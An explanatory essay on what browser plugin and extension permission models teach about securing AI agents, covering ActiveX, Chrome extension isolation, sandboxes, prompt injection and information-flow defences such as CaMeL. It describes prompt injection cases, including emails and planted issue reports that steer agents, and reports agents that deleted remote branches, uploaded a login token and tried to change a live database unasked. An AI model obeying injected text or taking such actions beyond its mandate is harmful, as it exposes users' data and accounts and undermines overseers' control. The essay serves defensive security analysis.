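# What browser plugins teach about permission models for autonomous AI agents

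## Plugins, extensions and AI agents

A permission model is the set of rules that determines what software may do with a person's computer, files and accounts. Web browsers have had several. In the 1990s they loaded plugins, native programs that handled content such as video and usually had the same access to the machine as the user. Attackers exploited plugins for years, and browser makers gradually stopped supporting them. Browsers still support extensions, which are add-ons written in web code that change the browser through interfaces the browser provides and limits.

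An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions toward a user's goal by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a file, sending an email or clicking a button. Many agents read pages and messages from strangers while they have access to the user's accounts. Browsers have long faced a similar problem, since they run code from strangers on machines that hold private data.

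### Why browsers had plugins and extensions

Early browsers passed much of what they could not display to a helper application, a separate program with its own window. Netscape Navigator 2.0 added a plugin interface, which Tech Monitor described as an evolution of the helper application that drew inside the page. TidBITS's *Netscape Announces Navigator 2.0* (1995) listed PDF documents, QuickTime video and Macromedia Director animations among the content that plugins would bring into the browser. Each plugin declared the content types it could handle. When a page contained something the browser could not show, the browser loaded the matching plugin, gave it part of the page and streamed the data to it. ActiveX, which Microsoft (1996) presented as a way to enliven static pages with animation, 3-D and video, did a similar job in Internet Explorer. O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode* notes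 that an ActiveX control could also scan the user's hard drive or turn off the computer.

Plugins did work that web pages of the time could not do. Google's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), which announced their removal from Chrome, credits them with the first mainstream use of video and audio on the web. Plugins could also run code faster than JavaScript, the language of web pages. Hackaday's *NPAPI And The Hot-Pluggable World Wide Web* criticizes browser makers for dropping plugins without meeting the need for that speed, and says that WebAssembly, the eventual substitute, has security critics too. Adobe (2021) was more positive when it ended Flash, its plugin for animation and video, saying that open standards, including WebAssembly, had become viable alternatives.

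An extension, by contrast, changes the browser itself, for instance by blocking advertisements, managing cookies or restyling pages. Chromium Blog's *Extensions beta launched, with over 300 extensions!* (2009) acknowledged that Firefox had already taught users to expect this when Google launched its own system. Google's engineers built theirs on web technologies, so writing an extension was about as easy as writing a web page. They also wanted the system to be more secure and not to slow the browser down. Each extension ships with a manifest, a file that lists the powers and website access it requests. But at launch, a new upload became available to users at once, and Google reviewed extensions by hand only in a few situations.

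Netscape announced its plugin interface, the Netscape Plugin Application Programming Interface (NPAPI), with Navigator 2.0 in September 1995. Microsoft announced ActiveX on 12 March 1996. Chrome's extensions reached beta users on 8 December 2009. In September 2013, Google announced that it would remove NPAPI from Chrome. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, scheduled the permanent removal for Chrome 45 in September 2015, according to its developer guide. Flash kept working in Chrome because it used a different interface there, but Adobe stopped supporting it after 31 December 2020 and blocked its content from 12 January 2021. Google then required extensions to move to Manifest V3, the third version of Chrome's extension format. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, the Chrome Web Store stopped accepting new public Manifest V2 extensions in January 2022, and by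 24 July 2025 Chrome users could no longer turn such extensions back on. The store removed the last of them on 31 August 2026, as Chrome Unboxed (2026) reported that day.

### Sandbox, least privilege, same-origin policy

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the browser or operating system, that a program cannot cross. For example, a script on a web page cannot simply open the files on the visitor's disk.

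The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's content. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) give the standard example of a user who has a bank's site and an attacker's site open at the same time. The policy prevents the attacker's page from reading or altering the bank's. It is separate from the sandbox, which protects the computer from web pages.

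Least privilege is the design rule that a program should have only the powers its job needs, and engineers may use either mechanism to follow it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to an agent that has to post a comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but it needs nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session.

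### How an agent works

Christodorescu and colleagues define agentic computing as AI models acting for users "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". The model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then produces a tool call, a short piece of text naming an operation and its details. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses this longer input to produce the next call, and the loop continues until it determines that the task is complete. Finding mentions of an event in recent emails and saving a summary might take a search, several retrievals and a write to disk. Outside companies may supply some tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to agents.

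Every action in the loop passes through ordinary software before it takes effect, and that software can check the action without relying on the model's judgement. How well the check works depends on the tool. A call to send an email to a named address is easy to assess, but a call to click a point on the screen reveals little about what the click will do, and Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules at the level of clicks and keystrokes are brittle. The text that accumulates in the loop also matters for permissions. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes it as an interaction history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses. Data from one web page may therefore remain available to the agent after it moves to another.

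Agents differ in what they can access. A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands, often on a programmer's own laptop. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, objects that desktop operating systems offer no good way to grant access to everything except the password manager, the bank and the stored login keys, because people do all their work under a single user account. Alpert approves of the default in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran commands in a sandbox that had no network access and could not write outside the project's folder.

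A chat agent with connected accounts works through services the user has linked to it, such as email, a calendar or shared documents. It may never access the user's disk, but an inbox can hold bank statements, contracts and password reset emails.

An agentic browser has a built-in or added AI agent that can read pages and, in some products, act on them. The agent usually sits in a side panel. *Mind the Web* (2025) sorts web-using agents by what they inherit from the user. Some run as extensions in the user's everyday browser and can use its open tabs, logged-in sessions and, with the right permission, local files. Others start a fresh browser on the same machine, without cookies or saved passwords. A third group runs on remote machines, cut off from the user's computer, although some let the user log in to a site and keep the login for later sessions. Any of the three could handle a request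 to compare flight prices, but the damage from a mistake would be very different in each.

All of these agents are at risk of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and outside material as one text, with no reliable marking of which part carries authority. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails and the agent sends the user's bank statements to the sender of one of them.

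### Four questions for any permission model

A permission model for a plugin, an extension or an agent has to answer the same four questions:

1. What can the program reach?
2. Who decides that?
3. When do they decide?
4. How does a grant end?

A browser plugin in the 1990s could usually reach whatever the user could. The user granted this access by installing the plugin, and it lasted until someone removed the plugin or the browser stopped loading it. A Chrome extension has narrower access, and more parties are involved in granting it. The developer requests permissions in the manifest, the user accepts them, and the store can refuse to carry the extension.

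There is still no agreement on who should grant permissions to AI agents, when they should do so, or when the permissions should end. The decision may be made by the user, an employer, the agent's maker or an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. It may be made before the task or during it. OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent asks for confirmation before completing a purchase. It is easy to overlook when access should end. A remote agent that stays logged in between sessions keeps its access after the task that required it is over.

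Timing may be the hardest of the four. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with apps on Android phones. An app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, and an analyst can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, and the powers it needs become known only when the user states a task. The task can also change. After the agent has commented on the GitLab issue, the user might ask it to summarize the same issue, which requires reading the discussion but not writing anything. Clearing the agent's accumulated text and working out a new set of powers from scratch would be secure, but the agent would lose the context it had built up. If it keeps that context, something has to choose the new powers while the context still contains text from strangers.

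### Comparisons with earlier insecure software

People who work on security have compared agents with several episodes in the history of computing. Franziska Roesner compared them with the web of the 1990s, when just visiting a bad site could expose a person to attack. Browser makers have since made it safe to visit almost any site, and Roesner told the University of Washington, where she and Kohlbrenner work, that agentic browsers are "a big step back for browser security". Their tests in early 2026 give her claim some support. Four of the seven products tested gave the agent enough access for a malicious site to get around the same-origin policy if a prompt injection succeeded, and the researchers demonstrated data theft on one of them, ChatGPT Atlas.

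*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) compares agent skills with early browser extensions. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that give an agent new abilities. An automated scanner found at least one potentially dangerous pattern in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills studied, which the paper compares with a figure of about 25% for early extensions that requested dangerous permissions. The similar percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because one counts packages with suspicious patterns and the other counts extensions that requested certain permissions. Nearly half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity faults, such as failing to fix the version of outside code they relied on; 5.2% showed patterns that suggested malice. The similar circumstances are more persuasive. In both markets, users trusted the packages by default, few people vetted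 them, and growth outpaced security.

Other comparisons concern the cause of prompt injection. In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's filter for dangerous websites, places it in a long line of flaws that come from mixing instructions with data. Most computers keep both in the same memory, which let attackers pass off data as code until processor makers added a feature to tell them apart. Web pages mix text with scripts and needed similar repairs. Lawrence says he doesn't know whether a language model could ever separate the two. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that picks up instructions as it works to a program that loads new code while running, as browsers do with plugins and extensions. Such programs usually run the new code in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, and browsers also know which address each script came from.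 For an agent's instructions, the origin is hard to establish and no dependable sandbox exists. An agent also can't ignore all outside instructions, because it learns how to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation.

Writers who compare AI agents to older operating systems disagree about whether the old remedies will work. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes Windows 95 as a system in which any program could do anything to any data, and in which restricting access would have broken thousands of existing programs. Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time until Microsoft finished moving its users to Windows NT, a different line of systems, in the 2000s. The essay argues that engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, whereas nobody knows how to design a secure AI, even in principle. Pirch, Horlboge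 and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, are more hopeful. After surveying open-source agents and studying four closely, they conclude that established operating-system techniques can mitigate many of the vulnerabilities, though some capabilities remain insecure by design.

These positions are partly compatible. Nobody knows how to build a model that planted text can never manipulate, but operating systems show how to limit the damage when a program misbehaves. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* likewise calls for systems that limit the effects of manipulation even if some attacks succeed.

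OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, likened prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and urged everyone to learn responsible use. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubts that the average person ever learned to avoid viruses. He observes that the fight against them has gone much better on phones, where the platform tightly restricts what software can do.

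However, tight restrictions hamper an agent more than they do most phone apps. Lawrence points out that an agent sealed off from the user's data and logins could do little harm, but it also could not book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a calendar reminder to the user's wife. Alpert suggests making the agent part of the browser, which already keeps each site's cookies from other sites. The user could then choose which sites to open to the agent, and the browser could enforce that choice.

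## Trusting the author or confining the program

Alpert's proposal relies on the browser to limit what an agent can reach, no matter who wrote it. Microsoft took a different approach in 1996, when Internet Explorer began telling users the publisher of a program before a web page could run it. Users who trusted the publisher could let the program do anything they could do themselves.

### ActiveX and Authenticode

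A user usually had to install a plugin by hand, whereas Internet Explorer could download and run an ActiveX control as soon as a page called for it. Under Microsoft's signing system, Authenticode, a publisher obtained a digital certificate from a company such as VeriSign, which vouched for the publisher's identity, and used it to sign the control. When a user opened a page that contained the control, the browser downloaded it and checked the signature. A valid signature established who had published the control and that nobody had altered it since. The user could then refuse the control or accept it, in which case the browser loaded it into its own memory and ran it with what O'Reilly calls "unrestricted access".

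Internet Explorer 3.0 checked signatures only at download and assumed that any control already on the hard disk was safe. By default, it refused unsigned code, according to Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996). A medium setting asked the user about unsigned code. A low setting accepted everything, and Microsoft advised against using it under any circumstances. These settings determined which native controls the browser accepted, but did not limit what a control could do afterwards.

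Controls written in Java were an exception, because the browser could run them in Java's sandbox. Microsoft called sandboxing the right approach in many cases and argued that signing complemented it. If a program needed to do more than a sandbox allowed, Microsoft thought its publisher should at least be identifiable.

Fred McLain, a Seattle-area programmer, set out to show that ActiveX was unsafe. On 17 June 1996 he posted Exploder, a control that waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and turned off the computer if the hardware allowed it. By 23 August he had signed it with a personal certificate from VeriSign. Authenticode could then confirm to visitors that the control came from McLain and that nobody had tampered with it, but it still shut down Windows for anyone who accepted it.

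Microsoft replied that this was accountability at work, because users had proof of who had published Exploder and could complain to him or, in extreme cases, take action against him. Microsoft acknowledged that Authenticode did not check software for bugs or malicious intent. But it expected that publishers who had to sign their names would increasingly offer online software as trustworthy as software in shops.

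After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate, the first it had ever revoked without the holder's permission. The revocation did little for people who used Internet Explorer 3.0, which could not check whether a certificate was still valid. Microsoft soon added the check in version 3.0.1. Supporters of ActiveX concluded that the system had contained the damage. Opponents pointed out that McLain had been open about what he was doing, and that another programmer could have written a control that caused harm secretly.

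When O'Reilly published its account, no one was known to have secretly released a malicious signed control. Signatures may have deterred some criminals, but ActiveX was still new. O'Reilly also notes that Internet Explorer kept no detailed logs of the controls it had run, so a secret attack would have been hard to trace.

### Li Gong's challenge

Bob Atkinson, the architect of Authenticode, defended it in early 1997 on the RISKS forum, a mailing list about the dangers of computer systems. The replies took up most of the next issue, RISKS Digest (1997). In one, Li Gong, the security architect for the rival technology Java, asked Atkinson how to set up a Windows 95 computer so that an ActiveX control could read and write files in one temporary directory and nowhere else.

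Gong believed that Java could do this and ActiveX could not, although a developer might have to customize part of Java's security system. An Authenticode signature on a native control only helped the user decide whether to download it. However much the user knew about its author, a running control could call the operating system directly, and Windows 95 had no internal protection that might have stopped it.

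The missing boundary also weakened Microsoft's argument about accountability. Jerry Leichter, another contributor, pointed out that the signature, the evidence against an attacker, was stored on the machine under attack, where it might last a few milliseconds. David Hopwood said that a running control could also overwrite or forge logs, whereas a system that restricted the code could keep a reliable record. Leichter added that few victims would connect the harm with its source if a control did its damage on its hundredth run or altered another program that misbehaved later. Even a victim who made the connection might have no legal remedy. Gong called accountability "a potential, not a reality" because he thought there would be no software industry if software had to carry serious liability.

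### Honest authors and buggy plugins

Hopwood's main objection concerned authors who meant no harm. According to him, Microsoft's documentation encouraged users to ask whether a signer was malicious, when the more relevant question was whether the signer could write secure code. Any web page can supply data to a control. If the control has a bug, a hostile page may be able to take it over and use all its powers, and the user will see only the honest publisher's signature. Releasing a corrected version did not solve the problem, because the old version still had a valid signature and an attacker could go on distributing it. Holland (1997), in *Re: Active X exploit*, made the general point on another mailing list that authenticating code and securing it are different problems.

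Some of the dangers did not require a bug. Kevin McCurley told the RISKS forum about a page at a site called DigiCrime that loaded a control from Microsoft, so visitors saw an official-looking Microsoft seal. O'Reilly gives the example of a signed control that a large company writes to delete temporary files. The web page supplies the file name, so another site could use the control to delete something important.

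Brent Laminack imagined two controls that happened to use the same file. The first stored a menu of the commands available on the computer, including one that erased the disk, and the second ran every command it found there. Each control did what its author promised, but together they destroyed the user's data. Laminack's case is probably the closest of these to an AI agent, which routinely passes the output of one author's tool to another's.

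Java and Flash showed how serious a problem buggy plugins could become. Both came from well-known companies whose intentions users had no particular reason to doubt. Between July 2010 and June 2011, Microsoft's security software blocked more than 27.5 million Java exploits, between a third and a half of all the attacks it stopped, according to eWeek. Kaspersky's *Java under attack* counted 14.1 million attacks with Java exploits from September 2012 to August 2013, a third more than in the previous twelve months. The number of vulnerabilities reported in Java rose from 51 to 161 over the same two periods. Oracle, Java's owner, had patched all the critical ones by the time Kaspersky published its study, but six weeks after the latest version came out, only 42.5% of the Java users in Kaspersky's data had installed it.

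Cisco (2014) attributed 91% of compromises in 2013 to Java, but that figure covers only the compromises that one security product, FireAMP, recorded on the computers it monitored. Java's monthly share of all the web malware Cisco encountered that year was between 5% and 14%.

Attackers soon moved on to Flash. Microsoft found that Java applets, small programs run by the Java plugin, fell from almost half of the objects it detected on malicious pages in some quarters of 2014 to a negligible share by the end of 2015. Flash made up between 93.3% and 99.2% of such objects in each quarter of 2015. Recorded Future's *Gone in a Flash* ranks the vulnerabilities used in exploit kits (ready-made packages of attacks) during the first nine months of that year, and eight of the top ten were in Flash. The ranking is based on how often web sources linked a flaw to a kit, so it reflects attention as well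 as use.

Confinement can fail, as it did with Java. Applets normally ran in a sandbox, but according to eWeek's *Java Attacks Surge in 2013*, the flaws that exploit kits used most often were ways around it. Microsoft describes one that let an unsigned applet run code with all the privileges of the current user. The sandbox was part of the Java plugin, and when it failed, often nothing else protected the user's files from the applet.

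Signing may also have helped more with Java than with ActiveX. From January 2014, Java required signatures on all browser applets by default, and Microsoft lists this among the changes behind the decline. However, Internet Explorer began blocking out-of-date controls later that year, and in 2015 Chrome stopped supporting the interface that many applets needed, so it is hard to say how much signing contributed.

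### Chrome's separate processes and isolated worlds

Like plugins, Firefox's early extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could write any file or start another program. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) analyzed 25 popular extensions and found that 88% needed less than the full set of privileges. Removing the excess would have been difficult because 76% used interfaces that were more powerful than necessary. The paper proposed a new extension system for developers who mean well but are not security experts, and Google adopted the design for Chrome.

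In this design, an extension has a core and content scripts. Content scripts read and change web pages. Hostile pages can attack them most easily, so Chrome gave them very little power. Originally, a content script could only access the page it was running on and send messages to the rest of the extension. The core holds the extension's permissions, such as permission to read bookmarks, and does not deal with pages directly. Chrome runs the core and the content scripts in separate processes, so the operating system keeps their memory apart. An attacker who takes over a content script still has to get the core to do something harmful.

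Chrome also protects content scripts through a mechanism called isolated worlds. A content script and the page it works on share the page's contents, but each has its own JavaScript functions and variables, which the other cannot access. If a content script copies text from the page and carelessly puts it back in a form that can run as code, any code in the text runs in the page's world, where it has none of the extension's powers.

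Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, tested how well this worked. They reviewed the 50 most popular extensions and 50 others picked at random, and built attacks to confirm the flaws. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, but only three extensions had one in a content script.

The effect of isolated worlds is clearest in one common mistake, inserting untrusted data into a page as if it were part of the page's own code. In extension cores, which isolated worlds did not protect, this mistake caused 20 of the 50 vulnerabilities. Six extensions made it in their content scripts, where it endangered only the website. Carlini and colleagues thought it unlikely that developers had been more careful when writing content scripts, so the difference probably came from the browser.

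The author's reputation was a poor guide to safety. Vulnerabilities were found in 22 of the popular extensions and 18 of the randomly chosen ones. Carlini and colleagues reached the developers of 32 vulnerable extensions, and 19 of them fixed the flaws. Two of the extensions that remained unpatched in February 2012 were Google's.

Isolated worlds stopped so many attacks that the division between content scripts and the core was rarely needed. Carlini and colleagues therefore examined what would have happened if isolated worlds had failed. For 61 extensions whose content scripts had no known flaws, they checked which requests the core would accept from a content script under an attacker's control. The division would have fully protected the core in 62% of them. In the other 38%, the developers had undone it by accident or on purpose. An attacker would have gained all of the core's permissions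 in four extensions and some of them in 19. AdBlock's core, for example, let its content script choose from a set of ready-made functions, but checked the choice so loosely that a compromised script could have run any code.

The division also did not protect against the most common danger. In 44 of the 50 core vulnerabilities, the core fetched a script or some data over an unencrypted connection, where someone on the same network could alter it. None of this material passed through a content script. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a platform should require the division, which they called privilege separation, but should never rely on it alone. They also recommended banning some unsafe ways of loading scripts. About 1.4% of extensions included native plugins, which none of Chrome's mechanisms could confine. Google reviewed those extensions by hand before listing them.

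### Sandboxes for coding agents

Makers of coding agents are again relying on the operating system to enforce limits. The language model usually runs on a company's servers, so a sandbox on the user's machine confines the commands the agent runs there. The default sandbox that Alpert liked in OpenAI's Codex allows writing only within the project's folder, which is close to what Gong asked for in 1997.

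*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior, of what such a boundary could prevent. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change a live database. Anthropic attributes all of these to an overeager model that took initiative in ways the user had not intended. There was no attacker, and the users worked for the company that made the agent, so Authenticode's check of the publisher would not have prevented these incidents.

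A sandbox without network access would probably have stopped all three actions, since each seems to have involved another machine. It would also have stopped the agent from downloading a code library or publishing work the user wanted published. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Some users instead choose a mode that removes all the checks.

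Configuration is a bigger burden for agents than it was for extensions, because an agent's needs change with the task and the user may have to adjust the sandbox for each project. A sandbox also cannot block an action that is permitted but that the user did not want. An agent that needs permission to delete files in the project's folder can delete the wrong one. Programmers can often undo such a mistake because they usually keep earlier versions of their code, but users have no such safeguard when an agent works with email or bank accounts.

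### The same division in agentic browsers

An agent in a browser needs the network and often the user's logins, so its maker has to draw the boundary somewhere else. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examines two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions that act as agents, one of which had six million users. It found that all nine are divided in much the same way as Chrome's extension system. A protected background process or its equivalent receives the user's instructions, contacts the language model and carries out the resulting actions. Other processes display the web pages, and content scripts with limited powers run in those processes and send page content to the protected side as messages.

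Lee and colleagues then tested what would happen if an attacker exploited a browser bug to take over a process displaying a web page. Chrome's public vulnerability record included at least one bug that allowed this every two months, on average, between January 2023 and December 2025. The division is supposed to protect the agent even after such a takeover, but it failed in all nine products. An attacker could give the agent instructions as though they came from the user, and could read stored data such as past conversations. In one demonstration, the attacker retrieved a paper the user had submitted to an academic conference and sent deceptive emails in the user's name.

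The failures occurred because the protected side did not verify that an instruction had come from the user and did not restrict which processes could read the stored data. Developers of ordinary extensions had made similar mistakes in 38% of the cases that Carlini and colleagues checked. The two studies tested for different things, so that figure can't be compared directly with nine out of nine. Lee and colleagues also left out closed-source browsers such as ChatGPT Atlas, which are harder to analyze. Both results show that a platform can force developers to divide their software and still leave them free to accept dangerous messages across the division.

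Lee and colleagues recommend checking the origin of every instruction and restricting access to stored data, both of which developers could do with ordinary engineering. But even a perfect boundary of this kind has to let page content through, because the agent's job is to read it. The core of an ad blocker can treat page text purely as data, whereas an agentic browser passes it to the model. Separate processes can therefore stop a hostile page from forging the user's instructions, but they cannot stop prompt injection through the page's text.

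### The agent as a trusted employee

Companies routinely give people powers that no sandbox could make safe. An accountant can make payments and an administrator can read other people's files, partly because the employer knows who they are and can hold them responsible. If an agent is more like an employee than a plugin, trusting it based on identity might be reasonable after all.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared models with employees in October 2026 but drew a different conclusion. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he proposes that companies treat advanced models as insider risks, security staff's term for the harm that people with legitimate access can do. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, and he does not assume that models are malicious. Constantin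 (2026) reported the essay for The Next Web in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*.

Nadella notes that companies already manage powerful insiders by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges, logging what they do and setting boundaries around it. He wants companies to do the same with models, and to keep the controls outside the model, where it cannot change them. He says they need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop a model mid-task, which he compares to an emergency brake.

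Identity matters much less here than it did in Authenticode. It lets a company attach limits and records to a particular agent but does not justify lifting those limits. Nadella says a company remains responsible for what a model does, whatever assurances the model's provider gives, and that the most trustworthy system will be the one "that enables us to trust the model the least". His proposal is best understood as confinement with monitoring added.

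Monitoring also depends on confinement. Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read. ActiveX could not provide this, for the reasons Leichter and Hopwood gave in 1997, and an agent with access to its own logs would have the same problem. Nadella also thinks models can and should test each other, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another.

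The emergency brake is useful only if someone notices a problem in time. Exploder's victims had ten seconds, and an agent can send a confidential file in less. A brake would be more helpful against an agent that keeps making the same mistake for an hour.

Microsoft had taken a warmer tone a year earlier. Its *Beware of double agents* (2025) predicted that organizations that treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat" would succeed, although it also called for proper controls.

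*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) takes the comparison with employees further than Nadella does. It argues that conventional cyber security cannot be the answer to AI insiders, and that specialists in protective security should work on the problem with AI experts. This is partly right, because confinement cannot prevent an agent from misusing access it needs for its job, for example by sending the right attachment to the wrong person. Employers face the same problem with staff, and respond with vetting, supervision and the threat of dismissal.

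Supervision carries over to agents fairly well. Testing can replace some of the vetting, and Nadella wants companies to test their systems continuously, including against attacks. The threat of dismissal is harder to replace. It works on people because they need their jobs, and there is little reason to expect it to work on a model. A company could try to hold the model's maker legally responsible, but Gong doubts that the software industry could bear that liability.

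## When content is taken for instructions

An employee who opens a stranger's letter demanding a payment usually knows that the stranger has no authority over the company's money, but a program often cannot determine whether its input comes from someone with authority. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its legitimate powers because of outside input. Prompt injection turns AI agents into confused deputies. Browser extensions had a version of the same flaw. Browser makers could remove most of it with a simple rule, but nobody has found an equally simple one for agents.

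### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run its compiler and name a file to receive debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics file. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes replaced the billing records.

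The compiler's code had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using for a particular request. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and an ordinary customer would have none for the billing file.

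### Page data that ran as code

Speeddial, one of the Chrome extensions in the 2012 review by Carlini and colleagues, kept a list of recently closed pages. It copied their titles into one of its own pages without checking them. If a website put code in a page's title, the browser would run that code with all the permissions the user had granted Speeddial.

Carlini and colleagues proposed banning extensions from loading scripts over an unencrypted connection and from using inline scripts, which are code written into the text of a page. Extensions would have to keep their code in separate files, in their own package or on a server the developer had approved. The first ban would have prevented 28 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities, and the second would have prevented 20. Together they would have prevented 47, because they overlap slightly.

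The ban on inline scripts doesn't require the browser to judge whether a title is malicious. The title still appears on the page, but no code in it can run. The two bans would have broken 80 of the 100 extensions, but developers could have repaired all of them without significant changes. Carlini and colleagues rejected a third ban, on fetching data over unencrypted connections, because it would have permanently disabled some functions in 14% of extensions.

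Carlini and colleagues also wanted the bans to be compulsory. The developers of 31 extensions had caused at least one vulnerability by neglecting two simple, optional precautions. Google adopted a slightly stricter policy in Chrome 18, at first only for extensions that used new features. According to the researchers, this policy would have removed every core vulnerability in their sample and permanently broken two extensions.

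A ban on scripts could not fix every flaw. The Google Voice extension turned phone numbers on web pages into links and asked for confirmation before placing a call. It could not distinguish the user's clicks from clicks generated by the page, so a malicious site could have placed a call from the user's account without running its own code in the extension. The review found only one flaw of this kind, but it resembles prompt injection more closely than the others do, because the extension would have been performing its normal function for the site instead of the user.

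### Why agents have no equivalent ban

Some argue that no rule about the form of text can let an agent separate outside content from the user's instructions. The agent must read outside content to do its job, and that content reaches the language model as text, just as the instructions do.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models do not separate instructions from content the way databases can. In SQL injection, a website's database runs text entered by a visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter's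 system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, the model receives the request and the hidden text as parts of the same input.

Agents need outside content, and some of what they need looks like an instruction or an advertisement. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a discussion in which a participant imagined an agent planning a trip. The user might want the agent to consider an advertisement for a discounted flight but ignore one that falsely reports a virus, and a rule against advertisements would block both.

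Sometimes the outside text is the task itself. Programmers often assign a coding agent an issue (a bug report or change request) that someone else may have submitted. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench and Malicious Issue Requests*, reports on a benchmark by Singh, Yang and Chen that gave malicious issues to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop. Over 4,176 runs, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every safeguard in the agent and the model. An agent has to follow instructions in issues to do this work. Even a perfect way to separate instructions from data would therefore not have solved the problem, because someone would still have to decide which requests were acceptable.

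Current models receive instructions and data as the same text, but they may still be able to tell them apart. People also receive orders and information in the same language, and they usually know whose orders count. Developers can mark outside content as data and train models to give it less authority. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but he describes them as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks one. A model may therefore resist most attacks, but its resistance depends on how it interprets each text, whereas parameterized queries work for any text.

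A filter for suspicious phrases is no substitute, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. This problem only affects rules about the text itself. A system built around a language model can instead restrict what the text can cause, as Chrome's policy did when it left hostile titles on the page but limited their effects. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends that designers concentrate on safeguards outside it.

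A simple rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could not open the user's files, because the stranger can't. This would prevent much of the damage from prompt injection, but it would also stop the agent from looking something up in those files to answer a customer's question, which is a large part of what people want an email agent to do.

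### CaMeL and information-flow labels

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep more of the agent's usefulness. The system starts from a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that this pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. CaMeL also labels the data and checks the labels before each tool call.

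*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) mentions an attacker who alters a recipient's address. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget to the accountant whose address is in the notes from Monday's meeting, but an outsider who can edit the notes has replaced that address with another.

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the notes, extracts the address, opens the budget and sends it.
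2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the notes to the second model, which has no tools. That model returns the outsider's address, and the interpreter labels the address as coming from the notes.
3. The interpreter opens the budget and labels it with the people who may read it. The accountant is on the list and the outsider is not.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the recipient with the budget's permitted readers. The outsider is not one of them, so it blocks the email.

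If the notes had also told the agent to delete the user's files, it would not have done so, because the program contained no such step. Willison's original pattern alone would have prevented the deletion, but not the email, since the agent followed its plan and only the address was false. Hardy's compiler had no record of where each value came from. The labels provide one, and it stays attached to the value until someone uses it.

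Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and it is much older than language models. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a simple version with two labels. Private data may not go to a public tool, though public data may go to a private one. An agent could therefore copy a weather forecast into the user's diary but could not post the diary on a website. The software can enforce this rule without understanding either text.

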